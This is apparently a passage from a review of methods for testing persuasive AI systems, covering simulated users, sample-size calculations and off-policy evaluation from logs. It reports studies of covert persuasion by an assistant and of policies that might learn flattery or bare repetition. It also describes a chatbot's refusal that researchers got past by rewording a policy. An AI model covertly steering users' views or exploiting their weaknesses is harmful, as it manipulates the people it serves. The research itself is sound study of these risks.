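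*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to groups by having GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had run on people. These tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost, whether the number of deaths affects how deliberate a military incident seems, and whether a proposal loses appeal when it comes from an adversary. Participants decided alone, discussed the matter as equals or advised a leader.

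The simulation matched the human conclusions in all three individual experiments, and its effects pointed the same way as the human ones in five of six group comparisons. This is encouraging, but random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time. The experiments also test well-known biases, which GPT-4o had probably read about in training, so a new tactic discovered by a policy would be a harder test.

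Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a biased simulation can improve an estimate from human data. They used prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form calculates

corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect in a small matched sample)

A small human study can correct most of the exaggeration in a simulated effect. Suppose thousands of simulated participants show an effect of 20 points, while a small study finds an effect of 6 points among people and 19 among simulated participants with the same profiles. In that study, simulation overstated the effect by 13 points, so the corrected estimate is 20 − 13 = 7 points. This estimate is more precise than one from the human study alone only if the simulated answers track real differences between people. In the foreign-policy experiments, adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates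 from a human sample that overrepresented certain groups.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Developers often check a simulator by asking whether its answers resemble people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether passing this check is evidence that a simulator can predict persuasion. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment with 11 climate messages and exercises. Three language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, policy support and environmental action, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

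The models' answers differed from those of the real people they simulated by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly matching the 23 to 24 points of two standard regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The size of one error doesn't determine the size of the other, because an effect is a difference between conditions. A simulator can rate everyone 20 points too high with a message and still get its effect right, as long as it makes the same error without the message. If it is correct without the message and 8 points too high with it, its estimate of the effect is off by 8 points.

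Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the error in the effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation reduced the overall error in effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

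The models were particularly poor at predicting action. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was just 0.11 among people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.75 with the prompt about values and obligations. The simulated answers seem to overstate how often people who believe in climate change act on it. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, but those on action followed no clear pattern. A simulator that responds sensibly to messages meant to change beliefs may therefore be of little use for predicting what people will do. All three models were small and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may make smaller errors.

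### Did this argument change your mind?

Averages over many people can hide errors about particular arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) examined individual replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark replies that change their view. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one reply to the same post that had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

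The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so even the best model was right only 59% of the time. Predicting whether one stranger will concede a point is hard for anyone, and the study did not compare the models with human forecasters. Some replies counted as failures may also have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which is evidence of the shared biases that *MIMESIS* warns about.

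The models also accepted replies at very different rates. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 32%. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, instead of playing the poster, its acceptance rate fell to about 20%, but its overall error rate hardly changed. Changing the role in the prompt could thus make the same arguments look four times as successful without making the simulator more accurate.

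Some of the differences involve tactics that a policy might learn. Purely emotional replies succeeded 41.7% of the time with posters but only 24.3% with the models. Only about 60 replies (1%) were purely emotional, so the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, did better with the models (49.1%) than with posters (42.9%). People were also more likely to accept replies that introduced new material, while the models more often accepted replies that used much the same words as the original post. A policy trained on these models might learn to cite credentials and stay close to what the listener has already said, which could be the wrong approach with people. These are correlations, though, because nobody randomly assigned the content of the replies.

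### A simulated listener with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to build a better simulated target for persuasion. In PersuasionTrace, their system for tracking beliefs during a conversation, people rated their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation and after each message, while GPT-5 argued against their initial leaning. The 44 people whose beliefs barely moved ended an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, and the other 40 ended an average of 44 points closer. The overall average was about 23 points, so a simulator in which every user moved 23 points would match the average but resemble neither group.

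Their simulated listener uses a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, for example, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. If the probability of that belief rises, so does the probability of the main claim. The researchers built networks for 27 claims, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs each.

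After every message, the listener updates in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It labels which beliefs each one concerns, which way it pushes them, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or credibility.
2. The network adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs. The adjustment depends on the argument's relevance and on whether this listener responds mainly to logic, emotion or credibility.
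3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

The researchers compared the Bayesian listener with two ordinary language-model listeners, one of which had a description of the network in its prompt. They first had GPT-5.4 rate how human each conversation looked, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian listener scored 81.3, real people 80.0, and the language-model listeners 64.7 and 64.2, so describing the network in the prompt didn't help without the explicit updates. But these scores reflect only a language model's judgment, and a smaller model from the same family wrote the Bayesian listener's replies.

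A comparison with real outcomes was much less decisive. Using one claim and data from 76 people, the researchers gave each simulator one person's initial beliefs and compared the result with the outcome for another person who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.1429 for the Bayesian listener and 0.1450 and 0.1454 for the language models, a difference of at most 0.0025. Using one person's outcome to predict another's gave a slightly larger error, 0.1507, so this test could hardly have shown that any of the simulators was unrealistic.

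The clearest differences appeared when the persuader offered no arguments. Moore and colleagues created a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, this repetition moved the Bayesian listener 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did, but it moved the plain language model 7.6 points more and the language model with the network in its prompt 9.8 points more. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain language model by 0.3 points, while repetition moved it by 89.

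The choice of listener also changed the ranking of persuaders. Ranked against five leading language models, the naive persuader came second with the plain language-model listener, first with the language-model listener given the network description, and last with the Bayesian listener. A policy trained on either language-model listener could learn to repeat itself instead of arguing.

The Bayesian listener's resistance is partly built in, because its update rule gives little weight to a message without logic, emotion or credibility. That seems a reasonable assumption about people, but the researchers did not test the naive persuader on them. They also did not train a persuader on any of the three listeners and then test it on people, and they leave to future work whether such training would transfer.

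## How many participants does a test need?

A test needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large. About 50 people per group are enough to show that a conversation with a leading chatbot changes political attitudes. Showing that one persuasive tactic works better than another usually takes hundreds or thousands per group, and detecting an effect confined to a few vulnerable people can take tens of thousands.

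### The basic calculation

Researchers usually plan for 80% statistical power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually use a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a difference in one direction or the other 5% of the time if there were none. With two groups of equal size, each needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ Δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers, σ² is the variance and Δ is the difference to detect. A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all trials would fall short by chance. An effect another 0.84 standard errors from zero leaves only 20% of trials short.

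In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults rate policies from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuasive chatbot. The standard deviation of the ratings was 25.7 points before the conversation and 27.1 after, so 25 is a realistic value for σ. The following numbers use that value.

| True difference | People per group | With a prior measure correlated at 0.8 |
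|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 35 |
| 5 points | 392 | 141 |
| 2 points | about 2,450 | about 880 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 | about 3,530 |

For a yes-or-no outcome, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) replaces 2σ², where p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares in the two groups. In the imagined test of urgency in selling home energy checks, 33% of one group and 28% of the other booked. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,330 householders per group.

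The last column of the table shows how much it helps to ask participants for their opinion before the conversation. Someone who liked a policy before a conversation will probably still like it afterwards, so the analysis can use the earlier rating to remove the predictable part of the later one. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, a share of 1 − r² of the variance remains. When r is 0.8, that share is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the trial needs only 36% as many people.

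A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic when a conversation moves some people much further than others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned on a prior rating that would explain 45% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.67, which reduces the number of participants needed to 55% of what it would be without that rating.

Language models could in principle supply a prior measure too, by predicting each participant's answer. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tried this on two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, adding the predictions improved precision by at most as much as recruiting 15% more participants would have, or about 250 people on top of 1,657. An ordinary regression on four questions about vaccines did nearly as well. In Ghana, where the researchers had no such questions, the predictions did not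 improve precision.

### How large are the effects of AI persuasion?

Researchers might base a test's sample size on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and human persuaders differed in persuasiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations. A test would need about 39,000 people per group to detect that difference.

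That would be far too many for a test of current chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, frontier models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The meta-analysis combined models as old as GPT-3 with newer ones, and single written messages with live conversations. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between studies, not chance, so the average is a poor guide to what a new study will find.

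The comparison group matters just as much. In the same experiments on expert persuaders, AI's effect was 13.9 points against a neutral chat, three times its lead over the debaters. In the 2025 political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Neither their best prompt nor personal information about the participant added as much.

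Effects are also much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had voters in three US states use a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. The assistant argued against some voters' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those voters' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

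The next table converts these effects into sample sizes, again with a standard deviation of 25 and no prior measure.

| Comparison | Effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation against a neutral chat | 13.9 points | 51 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 SD | 121 |
| AI against elite debaters | 4.6 points | about 460 |
| AI conversation against a written AI message | 2.9 points | about 1,140 |
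| Best prompt against a plain instruction | 2.3 points | about 1,870 |
| AI's effect five to ten months later | 1.9 points | about 2,720 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | about 13,600 |
| Personal information against none | 0.43 points | about 53,000 |

A test of whether training on simulated users made a chatbot more persuasive compares it with the untrained chatbot, which already persuades people, so the effect will probably be in the middle of this table or below.

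Tests of lasting change need many more people than tests of immediate change. In the expert-persuader experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were surveyed again five to ten months later. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 46 times as many people, and some of the original participants will not return for the second survey.

In ordinary use, many participants never encounter the strategy. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about basic income, but only a third did so in the first five weeks. The researchers then added a news story and suggested topics to the assistant for all participants, and the share rose to 60%. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If a strategy affects only the people it reaches, reaching half the participants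 instead of all of them halves the average effect and quadruples the required sample.

Velez and colleagues managed with 2,566 people in the final comparison partly because earlier answers predict later ones well. Their standard error was less than half what a plain comparison of the two groups would have given. Even so, the two-sided 95% interval for the covert effect just reaches zero, and the result was significant only because they had planned a one-sided test.

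### Why simulated effects are bad inputs

The formula squares the expected effect, so it also squares any exaggeration. In the earlier example of a retained effect of 0.25, a policy gained 20 points with simulated users and 5 with people. A researcher who plans for 20 points will recruit 25 people per group instead of the 392 needed to detect 5. The trial then has an 11% chance of detecting the real effect, and if it misses it, the result will look like evidence that the strategy does not work on people. With a retained effect of 0.5, which is roughly what Bickley's account of GPT-4's forecasts implies, the chance of detection is 29% instead of the planned 80%.

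Batistoni and colleagues show how far language models can misestimate the effect of a single intervention. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Four language models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. A trial planned on the 45-point estimate would be about 90 times too small, and one planned on the 8-point estimate about three times too small. The −5 estimate might have prevented the trial. A power calculation needs the size of an effect, so a simulator that gets only the direction right, as those tested by Hoq and Weninger did for several effects, is little help.

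Adding simulated participants increases the power to detect effects only in the simulator. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents cheap simulated respondents as a way to increase power. In its one-group example with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 1,000 simulated respondents give a power above 99.9%, compared with about 52% for 100 people. The arithmetic is right, but an effect found in the simulator may not exist in people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues in which language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

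A good starting point for choosing a sample size is the smallest effect that would change a decision. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5 points. They calculated that 500 people per group would give them 97.8% power to detect it, using their prior measure and a stricter significance threshold.

### The best of many simulated tactics

Choosing the tactic that does best among many in simulation further exaggerates its apparent effect. Suppose 20 tactics have real effects that average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The simulator's errors vary from tactic to tactic, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The tactic that does best in simulation will on average appear to be worth about 10.7 points, but its real effect will average only about 3.5.

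The winner usually owes its place to a large error in its favour. Of its apparent lead over the average tactic, the share that is real is

1² ÷ (1² + 4²) = 1/17

or about 6%. A researcher who believed the simulation would recruit 86 people per group when the real effect calls for about 800. Running the simulation for longer would not remove these errors. A policy trained by reinforcement learning searches through far more than 20 possibilities, so the problem is probably worse there.

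Some evidence supports the assumption that real tactics differ little. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. All eight raised the share who signed, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The top two were only 2.5 points apart, and separating them reliably could take more than 6,000 people per group. The whole experiment had 9,950 responses across the eight strategies and a control group, which was enough to tell the best strategy from the worst but left the order near the top uncertain.

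### Why small pilots overstate effects

Small human studies exaggerate effects for a related reason. If a tactic has a true effect of 2 points and a pilot has 50 people per group, the standard error is 5 points. Only a difference of about 10 points or more will be significant, so every significant estimate will be at least about five times the size of the true effect. About 7% of such pilots will reach significance. Their estimates will average about 12 points in size, and roughly one in eight will be in the wrong direction.

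If researchers publish or follow up only the significant pilots, the next team will start with an estimate six times too high. Hölbling and colleagues ran two checks for this kind of selection in their seven studies. One suggested that smaller studies reported different effects from larger ones, but the other found no studies missing.

A pilot's estimate can be a poor guide to how many participants a trial needs, as the vaccination trials show. Batistoni and colleagues treated a fifth of each trial as a pilot and compared its results with those from the participants they had held back. In Ghana, the estimated effect of a small cash payment was 22.4 percentage points in the pilot and 13.3 in the held-back group. For a larger payment, it was −6.9 points in the pilot and 11.2 in the held-back group. In Sweden, the estimated effect of the payment was 1.6 points in the pilot and 4.7 in the held-back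 group, so a trial planned on the pilot would have been almost nine times as large as necessary. Language models trained on the pilots mostly reproduced the pilots' errors in Sweden. In Ghana, they shrank the pilot's effects towards zero, which happened to bring some of them closer to the held-back estimates.

### Comparing many tactics

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If 20 tactics have no effect and researchers test each one separately at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so each tactic is tested at the 0.25% level. To keep 80% power for a 5-point effect, each group then needs about 750 people instead of 392. With 20 tactic groups and a control group, the total is nearly 16,000 people.

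Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used Holm's method, which is slightly less demanding. It applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and a looser one to each larger p-value in turn. The petition study used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. This suits a search for promising tactics, where one false lead among several good ones does little harm.

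The problem arose in the expert-persuader experiments, where the researchers calculated a separate effect for each human persuader, 318 estimates in all. Three were nominally above the AI's at the 5% level. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed the same test by luck, so the three results don't show that those people were exceptionally talented.

The same team also selected persuaders using one set of conversations and measured them using another. Before the main study, 1,154 ordinary people competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations to persuade strangers. The researchers invited the top tenth to the main study, where they moved attitudes by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people recruited without a tournament. Because the 7.2 comes from new conversations, it isn't inflated by the luck that helped these people qualify, although higher pay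 and three hours of practice may explain part of their lead. A developer could treat tactics from a simulation the same way, by screening several on modest human samples and then testing the best one or two on new people.

### Repeated measures and groups

Several answers from one person are worth less than the same number of answers from different people. If a participant rates an attitude m times after the treatment and the ratings have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

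σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

When ρ is 0.5, a test with four ratings per person needs 62.5% as many people as a test with one rating each, and adding more ratings can't reduce this below half.

Letting each participant try both versions of a system reduces the number of participants needed even more. With the same correlation, detecting a 5-point difference takes 196 people in total instead of 784, because each person serves as their own comparison. The *DiPS* trial used this design. However, the first conversation can affect the second. Someone who has just resisted an appeal to fear may be on guard against the next one, so the design works best for tactics whose effects don't carry over and for topics that don't overlap.

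People who share a village, a feed or a persuader may also resemble one another. The formula's result then needs to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. In the Ghanaian trial, vaccination had a correlation of 0.65 within villages, and the 1,350 people set aside for testing lived in 137 villages. With about ten people per village, the multiplier is nearly 7, so the 1,350 people provided roughly as much information as 200 unrelated people. An experiment that changed the feeds of whole online communities would lose information in the same way. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, having 56 debaters hold 1,030 conversations reduced precision by almost nothing, because persuaders of the same kind differed from one another by less than a point.

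### When only a few people are susceptible

Williams and Carroll made 2% of the people in their simulation vulnerable. Suppose a tactic moves that share of people by 20 points and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.4 points, and a trial would need about 61,000 people per group to detect it. A pilot of 300 would include about six susceptible people, and about three of them would be exposed to the tactic. The pilot would have about a 5% chance of finding a significant effect, hardly more than if the tactic did nothing.

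A trial needs far fewer participants if researchers can recognise susceptible people in advance and recruit only them. It would then need about 25 people per group, whom the researchers could find by screening some 2,500 volunteers. Even an imperfect marker of susceptibility would help. If 20% of the people it picked out were susceptible, the average effect would be 4 points and the trial would need about 610 people per group. A policy that has learned to target certain users may provide such a marker, because researchers can examine which users it treats differently.

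For very large shifts, it also helps to count the people who move a long way instead of comparing averages. If 2% of people shift by 50 points, comparing averages needs about 3,530 people per group, even with a prior measure correlated at 0.8. Counting those who move by at least 40 points needs only about 940, if ordinary changes follow a bell curve. Real answers probably include more large jumps than a bell curve would, because of carelessness or misreading, and this would raise the number needed. For a 20-point shift, counting barely helps, because many unaffected people change their answers by that much.

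### What a null result allows

A non-significant result may mean that the effect is small or that the trial had too few participants. The DiPS trial, for example, was small, and the interval for DiPS's lead over its simplest alternative was 30 points wide. To conclude that a strategy has no effect large enough to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, then test whether the true effect lies between those limits. In practice, they check whether the effect's 90% confidence interval falls entirely within the limits.

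Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this test to find out whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. They set the limits at 3.7 points either way. The estimated difference between the labelled and unlabelled chatbots was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any average effect of the label was small. The experiment did detect a larger effect when people were told that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and how, which cut its influence from about 13 points to 6.3.

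An equivalence test needs slightly more people than an ordinary one. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about 17.1 × σ² ÷ Δ² people per group, where Δ is now the limit. That is 428 people per group for a limit of 5 points and about 2,700 for a limit of 2. The limits apply only to the average effect, so an average below 2 points is compatible with a 50-point shift in almost 4% of people.

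The result for the coached debaters in the expert-persuader experiments is less clear-cut. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they improved by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). This change was not significant, but that does not show that coaching had no effect. The interval includes a gain of 2 points, but excludes one large enough to catch up with the AI, which was still about 4 points ahead.

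In some studies, the number of conditions limits the conclusion more than the number of people. The petition study found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. Its first experiment had 8,000 participants, but the correlation of 0.05 rests on 15 conditions and has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could easily exist. Better evidence that attitudes are a poor guide to action comes from the strategy of supplying facts about the issue, which was among the best at changing attitudes in the second experiment but the worst at producing signatures.

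A small test can miss a rare, recognisable harm, such as a participant sending money to a fraudster. If the harm's true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. If a test finds no cases among 150 people exposed to the strategy, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 2%, or one person in 50. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people without a single case.

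### What a pilot is good for

A pilot with 100 people estimates the standard deviation to within about 14%, which is accurate enough for the formula, but its estimate of the effect is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a standard deviation of 24.5 points from a pilot to set their equivalence limits, but obtained their planned effect by other means.

Pilots also expose practical failures. In their pilot, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr noticed that some conversations did not start as intended. They then tested the chatbot's opening messages and found that it refused to argue for one of the 60 policies, a flat tax, in five of ten attempts. After they reworded the policy, it complied every time. Without that check, they would have counted some participants as having talked to a persuasive chatbot when it had refused to argue. A pilot can also show how many people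 drop out, whether they understand the questions and how often the chatbot uses the tactic under test. That last figure can still be wrong if the pilot differs from real use. Velez and colleagues piloted their instructions extensively, even replaying participants' own earlier conversations, but still overestimated how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to use the tactic in an ordinary week.

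## Can logs of past user behaviour replace a new human trial?

A company that would need thousands of participants for a trial may already have records of millions of conversations, each showing what its system did and how the user responded. Off-policy evaluation can use these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. But a strategy found in simulation may include moves that the logging policy, the older system that produced the records, never made. Also, few logs record what users believe.

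### Three estimates from ten records

Suppose the company that offers free home energy checks has been sending its urgent message with probability 0.2 and its neutral one with probability 0.8. It has a log of ten records and wants to know how many people would book under a new policy that reverses these probabilities.

| Message | Result | Records | Weight | Weighted bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
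| Urgent | Booked | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Urgent | Did not book | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Neutral | Booked | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | Did not book | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The inverse-propensity estimator multiplies each outcome by a weight and takes the average:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w × r, where w = π_new(a|x) ÷ π_log(a|x)

Here n is the number of records, r is the outcome (1 for a booking, 0 otherwise), and x is the information the system had about the customer when it chose action a. The weight w is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the logging policy's. The new policy would send the urgent message four times as often, so each urgent record has a weight of 4. Each neutral record has a weight of 1/4. The estimated booking rate is 4.5 ÷ 10, or 45%.

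That is implausibly high. Only one of the three urgent messages and two of the seven neutral ones led to a booking, so no mixture of the two could do better than 33% on these records. The estimate is too high because the log happened to contain three urgent messages instead of the expected two, and each carries a large weight. Such errors cancel out on average over many logs, but an estimate from a single small log can be far off. Dividing by the sum of the weights (13.75) instead of the number of records gives 33%. This normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples but usually varies less.

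Instead of weights, the direct method uses a user model to predict how likely each customer is to book after each message, then averages the predictions using the new policy's probabilities. If the model predicts 30% for the urgent message and 25% for the neutral one, the estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 25 = 29%. Running a policy on simulated users is an elaborate version of this method. In both, if the user model is wrong, more records of the same kind may not correct it.

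The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the weighted records to correct it:

estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) × Σ w × (r − q)

where q is the outcome that the user model predicted for that record. In the example, the correction adds 4.6 points and brings the estimate to about 34%. The result is right on average if either the probabilities or the user model is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

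A good user model also makes the estimate more stable, but the benefit can be small. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Criteo, an advertising company where roughly one recommendation in a thousand leads to a click. Even a perfect model would predict about 0.001 each time, while the actual outcome is 0 or 1, so subtracting the prediction removes almost none of the variation.

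### What the log must contain

Weighting requires, among other things, that the system recorded the probability of each action at the time it chose that action. If the true probability was 0.2 and engineers later reconstruct it as 0.1, every weight for that action will be twice what it should be. *Beyond IPS* (2026) addresses advertising systems that kept no such record, and tests its approach in a simulator where the true value of every policy is known.

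The log must also record everything that affects both the action and the outcome. If sales staff send the urgent message to customers who sound keen, and nobody records how keen they sounded, the analysis will credit the message with bookings that would have happened anyway. A program that chooses the message at random, with probabilities based only on information in the log, avoids this problem.

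Finally, the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Suppose the new policy would send a neutral message half the time and flatter the customer the other half, but the logging policy never used flattery. If the neutral message succeeds 30% of the time, it contributes 15 points to the new policy's success rate. Flattery could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, however many records the logging policy produced.

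The inverse-propensity estimator would nevertheless return about 15%, as if flattery never worked. The problem would show in the weights, which should average about 1, as Weaver, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation of Content Blending in Station-Based Music Experiences*, but here would average about 0.5. The direct method would also return a number, but it would rely on the user model's unsupported prediction of how people respond to flattery, an extreme case of covariate shift. Policies trained on logs have the same problem, and *DiPS* warns that they may overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

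This condition is hard to meet with chatbots because they rarely write the same reply twice. If each word of a 50-word reply is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the reply's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Researchers can instead treat a broader choice, such as the tactic or the prompt, as the action. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) does this with prompts, but the log still shows only how users responded to the prompt the old system chose.

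### Why long conversations are hard

When a policy acts repeatedly, the weight of a conversation is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two tactics with equal probability at each of 20 turns, while the new policy chooses one of them 75% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 at turns that use that tactic and 0.5 at turns that use the other. A conversation that uses the favoured tactic at every turn has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, but only about one in a million logged conversations does this. A conversation that uses each tactic ten times has a weight of about 0.06.

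A few conversations therefore dominate the estimate. A common approximation for how much information remains is

effective sample size = n ÷ average squared weight

In this example, the average squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. A log of 10,000 conversations is then about as informative as 115 conversations with the new policy. If the new policy always used the favoured tactic, only about one logged conversation in a million would be useful. This matters for strategies that unfold over many steps, such as the one Dezfouli and colleagues' trustee learned.

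Engineers often cap the weights, for example by counting any weight above 100 as 100. This reduces the influence of rare records, but it also undercounts the results of the actions that the new policy favours most. In one Criteo test that Gilotte and colleagues examined, the estimate was stable enough to detect a 1% improvement only with a cap below 100, but the cap had to be above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

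Another approach replaces the weights with a model of the whole interaction. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) learns such a model from logs and uses it to simulate what would happen under a new agent. This avoids multiplying ratios but depends on the model being right about situations that the old agent seldom created. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes testing this by checking whether a simulator fitted to one system's users reacts realistically to a system that behaves differently.

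Developers often label logged conversations after the fact, for example as ones in which the user lost patience, and train a simulator to play a user with that label. The simulated user then has information from the start about how the conversation will end. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this biases the simulator and that, when the policy changes, the variance of the resulting measurements can grow geometrically. Replacing weights with a simulator may therefore bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

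### Predicting choices against unfamiliar persuaders

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether records of people facing one set of persuaders can predict how other people will respond to a different set. In the study's mobile game, a program plays a travel agent whose goal is always to get the player to choose a hotel. The program receives seven real reviews of the hotel with their scores and sends the player the text of one. The player then decides whether to go, and earns a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. A hotel is good if its review scores average at least 8 out of 10.

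Each agent followed a simple rule. A greedy agent always sent the best review, while an honest one sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Another sent the best review if the player had accepted its last offer, and an average one otherwise. The researchers chose twelve rules from 1,179 possibilities and split them into two sets of six. They collected 71,579 decisions from 210 people who played the first set, and 15,625 from 35 people who played the second. The task was to predict the second group's decisions using only data from the first.

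Shapira and colleagues added simulated players to the training data. On each round, a simulated player follows one of three rules. It can go if the agent's recent reviews matched the hotels' quality, go if a language model rates the review at 8 or above, or choose at random. To imitate learning, the simulation gradually shifts probability from these rules to simply making the right choice:

pᵢ after T rounds = pᵢ × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γ_T)

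where pᵢ is the initial probability of following rule i and each γ is a small random number, usually positive. As these probabilities shrink, the remaining probability goes to the right choice.

The researchers trained several prediction models, including a recurrent network like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used. In each round of training, the network learned first from simulated players and then from real ones. Its accuracy on the new agents rose from 82.6% to 83.6%. Nearly all the gain came from the hardest 15% of decisions, where 15 copies of the network with different random starting values disagreed. Accuracy on these decisions rose from 53.7% to 60.8%.

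That figure somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the hard cases based on where the network trained without simulated data was unsure. On the decisions that were hard for the network trained with simulated data, the gain was 4.3 points. Simulated data worked only as a supplement to real data. A network trained on simulated data alone was right 78.6% of the time, barely better than the 77.4% from predicting whatever most earlier players had done after the same review. Adding one simulated player per real player gave about 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of real players would have given.

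The simulated players improved the predictions only when they learned gradually. Otherwise, they made the predictions neither better nor worse. Random choices also improved the training data, even though they made the simulated players less like people.

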